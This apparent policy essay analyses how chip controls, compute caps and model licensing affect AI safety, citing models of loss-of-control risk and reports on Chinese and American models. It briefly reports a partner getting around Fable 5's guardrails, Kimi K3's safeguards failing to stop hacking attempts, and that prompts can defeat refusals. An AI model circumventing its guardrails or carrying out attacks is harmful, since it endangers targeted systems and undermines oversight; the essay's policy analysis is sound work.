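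US chip controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese developers but not American ones, which is similar to subsidising the Americans. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the regulator wants, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can stop racing and spend its cheap compute on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, because the race is still close.

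Supporters of chip controls often add that the United States should lead because its developers are more careful. The model supports this only in part. If developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, helping the one that thinks it is harder is better, but only if the disagreement is wide and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If they differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, helping the less careful one is often safer. A lead reduces the pressure on that developer to cut corners, while its careful rival cuts few corners even when behind.

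These results depend on the strong assumptions that developers choose once, the prize has a fixed size, and nobody enters or leaves the race. The United States also has several developers racing one another, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a wide American lead over China would not by itself let any of them relax.

### Moving compute to safety research

A government could change how developers divide their compute without changing the total amount. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The modeled "takeoff" begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it surpasses top experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and the developer's compute doubles every six months.

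The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan sets the probability of this at 75% over a full-speed takeoff, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Because this figure is a judgement, Gan also runs the model with 25%.

Safety research builds up knowledge S, which multiplies the danger from every later model by e<sup>−S</sup>. If safety research receives 5% of compute, a year of it adds about 1.03 to S and cuts later danger to 36% of what it would have been. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising that share to 20% therefore doubles the second half and makes learning 1.5 times as fast, so a year of research cuts later danger to 21%. If the extra compute comes from customers, their share falls from 45% to 30%, and by Gan's formula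 the value of their service falls by 18%.

Gan then supposes that a regulator will let customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from services during the takeoff. Moving customers' compute to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. In both cases the total danger accumulated over the takeoff falls by about half. Early safety work helps most because it reduces the danger for the rest of the takeoff, while customers value compute more later, when the models are better.

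At this budget, also taking compute from capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. But that depends on how much customers gain after the takeoff. If they would then get less than 63.5% of the developer's compute, it is better to take chips for safety from capability research. Gan notes that in one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers, so it would be better for that company to slow down.

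Competition makes such a slowdown hard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in the same takeoff. Making each of them spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, while a common limit on capability research, which stretches the takeoff from 18 to 69 months, lowers it to 4.1%. The slowdown works this well only if every company takes part, because when one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly follow.

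#### What a cut in total compute would do

None of Gan's rules takes compute away from the developer, but the equations can also be applied to a government cap that does. If a cap halved the developer's compute throughout the takeoff and the developer kept the same 50/5/45 split, the takeoff would last about 22 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 66%. These figures use the parameter values in *Prizes*.

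This result depends on the model's assumption that safety learning is determined by the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, so a cap slows capability research without slowing safety research. If the half of learning that needs dedicated compute also slows by the same square-root rule when there are fewer chips, learning falls to 85% of its former speed. The risk then stays at about 75%, because the four extra months only make up for the slower learning.

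Whether scarce compute makes AI safer depends largely on whether safety research needs time or chips. Jensen and colleagues assume it needs chips and Gan assumes it needs time, which is one reason their models give different impressions of the same policy.

### Rules on developers and on application companies

A third model, from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), concerns where a government should place a safety rule along the chain from AI developer to application company. The developer builds a general AI model to some level of safety, and the application company then improves it for a particular use. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

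A simple version shows how a rule can backfire. Each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Each company stops at 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than it earns, and the product ends up with a safety level of 1.0. The table shows what happens under three rules.

| Rule | Safety of the developer's model | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
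|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Application company must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Application company must reach 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The weak rule in the second row requires less safety than the companies would have provided without it, yet it makes the product less safe. The developer knows that the law will force the application company to reach a safety level of 0.9, so it spends nothing on safety. A strong rule on the application company raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep its partner from giving up, and the partner earns nothing.

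The rule on the developer raises safety and costs the developer almost nothing. If the developer also received a slightly larger share of the revenue, both companies would be better off than with no rule, because the law requires the developer to make an investment that benefits them both.

Laufer and colleagues also study a fuller version in which companies choose performance as well as safety and bargain over the revenue. In one example with three application companies, regulating only those companies made two of the three products less safe. Regulating only the developer made all three slightly safer, and regulating both worked best. Their model assumes that a regulator can measure safety as a single number, which is hard in practice. It also covers only products that reach customers, so it has little bearing on accidents inside an AI company.

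Chip controls don't set safety rules for either company. If compute is part of the cost of safety work, a shortage makes that work more expensive for both. In the simple version of the model, doubling both companies' costs would lower the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.5, although that version leaves out that a shortage would also make the AI less capable. Training-compute thresholds fit the model's policy implications better, because they use compute only to decide which developers have duties.

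### How Chinese models behave under the controls

The Chinese model Kimi K3, from Moonshot, trailed the best American models in July 2026 hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Forkast adds that users can quickly remove an open-weight model's safeguards in any case.

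K3 was therefore less able than its American rivals, perhaps partly because of the chip controls, but it attempted the hacking tasks. This does not show that American models refuse more often, because the testers switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. K3 is also the best open model at hacking, scoring 32% on a test of attacks on browser software, against 24% for the previous leader. AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

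Three months later Moonshot made a different choice, removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the model's weights. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had found such material in the data for a middle stage of training and in its reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot kept the general programming material.

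K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a version trained without the removal scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The removal thus roughly doubled the model's failure rate. But The Next Web reported that the model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the gain. Finding flaws in software is similar to ordinary programming, and a model that is good at one will usually be fairly good at the other.

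K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so its hacking score rose 48 points from 33% without a new large pretraining run. A cap on the largest training runs would probably not have prevented that. No chip rule required Moonshot to remove the data, either. The company said it did not want to release weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. A week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot must have filtered its data before then, though it may have expected such a rule.

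Removing data has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user's prompts can get past a refusal but can't give the model a skill it never learned. Someone with the weights could still train K3.1 Pro on hacking material, with far fewer chips and much less expertise than it took to build the model.

### A licence requirement on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to models instead of chips. Anthropic's two most advanced models at the time, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were versions of the same system, but Fable had extra guardrails for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models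 for everyone.

The government acted because a partner had found a way around Fable's guardrails that gave users something close to Mythos's abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models.

In late June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Many of these organisations run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence.

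MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic's models returned with added filters to detect and block harmful hacking requests. While Anthropic refined the filters, it sent some routine programming tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, to avoid blocking honest users. It also promised to let the government test future models before release, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

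This episode is the clearest contrast with chip controls. In under three weeks, a rule on two models changed which requests they would answer, while the number of chips Anthropic had stayed the same. Chip controls take years to affect models and do not directly affect which requests a model refuses.

The licence requirement was also blunt. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The government obtained vague commitments in return. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to detect security risks proactively, to "work diligently" with the government on standards, and to report malicious activity. The quoted terms do not specify how often the guardrails must hold.

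The same method would not work on every developer. Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it can switch off. Moonshot is not subject to Commerce Department orders and cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Chips are one of the few things the US government can still restrict for foreign open-weight models, even if restricting them does little to make the models behave better.

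### Time for safety work, or chips for it

The best argument that scarce compute helps safety is that researchers need time to find out why models misbehave, and they don't get that time if each model is obsolete before they can study it. Anthropic made this case in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. It said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, can keep up. In September Dario Amodei called for a broader industry slowdown, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

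The argument requires that safety research can advance even if the most capable models stop improving. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a study on the forum LessWrong, rated safety papers by how much they depended on capable models. Only 1.9% of those from 2025 depended on frontier models, down from 6.5% in 2023. The share was 7.3% among the most-cited quarter of papers. Research that tests and evaluates models depended on capable models more than theoretical work did. Most published safety research could therefore continue during a slowdown, though AI companies may not publish some of the work that most needs frontier models.

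Extra time also helps little if safety research is unproductive. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator that caps the monthly danger but allows at most 12 months of delay, because a rival would otherwise catch up. The last model is about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety knowledge has to halve the danger nearly six times. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total is 17 months, and the developer has at most 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured its productivity.

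The opposing argument is that safety researchers need chips too, and that a company short of chips will cut their share first. Their need for chips is growing as AI agents take over parts of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. In 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and a good one, according to TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The problem had a numerical score, which suits agents, but many safety questions don't have one. Where agents can do the work, though, a shortage of compute reduces how much safety research gets done.

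#### The share that safety gets

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, according to figures Anthropic published, safety work received about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work covered alignment, testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research was about 12%. Infobae notes the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs.

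The figure is weak evidence because it covers one week at one company, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. Still, it suggests that a lack of chips is not the main reason why safety research gets so little compute. Doubling safety's share to 12% would reduce the rest of Anthropic's research compute from 94% of the total to 88%. With Tadepalli's weight of 0.45 on research compute, algorithms would improve about 3% more slowly. A company that wanted to do more safety research could do it now, and a cap would not give other companies a new reason to do it.

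A cap could still change safety research's share of compute in either direction. If it limited only training runs, companies would move the freed chips to whatever use they found most valuable, which could be safety research or something else. If it limited total compute, every team would have to compete with paying customers for chips. Companies would probably protect research they believe they need to sell their products, such as work on refusals, before research into risks that may be years away.

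Some of this can be checked, since Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the compute figures it publishes. If compute becomes scarcer because of a rule or demand, people will be able to see from the figures whether the 6% rises or falls. A government could also require the same figures from other companies.

Verifying how companies use their compute would be difficult. Dean and Larsen argue that companies could cheat the simplest kind of audit, and that better methods could hold the error to about 6%. That is as large as the whole share that Anthropic reports for safety. Auditors might detect a large shift out of capability research, but a company could probably invent or abandon a small safety programme without their noticing. It would also be hard to decide what counts as safety work, since making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

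The models differ on whether safety research depends on time or on compute, and experiments could test this. Researchers could vary the compute spent on safety problems, as the AI Security Institute did with hacking tasks, for instance by repeating Anthropic's $18,000 project with $2,000, $6,000 and $50,000 of compute. If the results barely changed, a cap on compute would do little harm to safety research. If they improved steadily with the budget, a cap that did not exempt safety research would slow the work that the delay was supposed to help.
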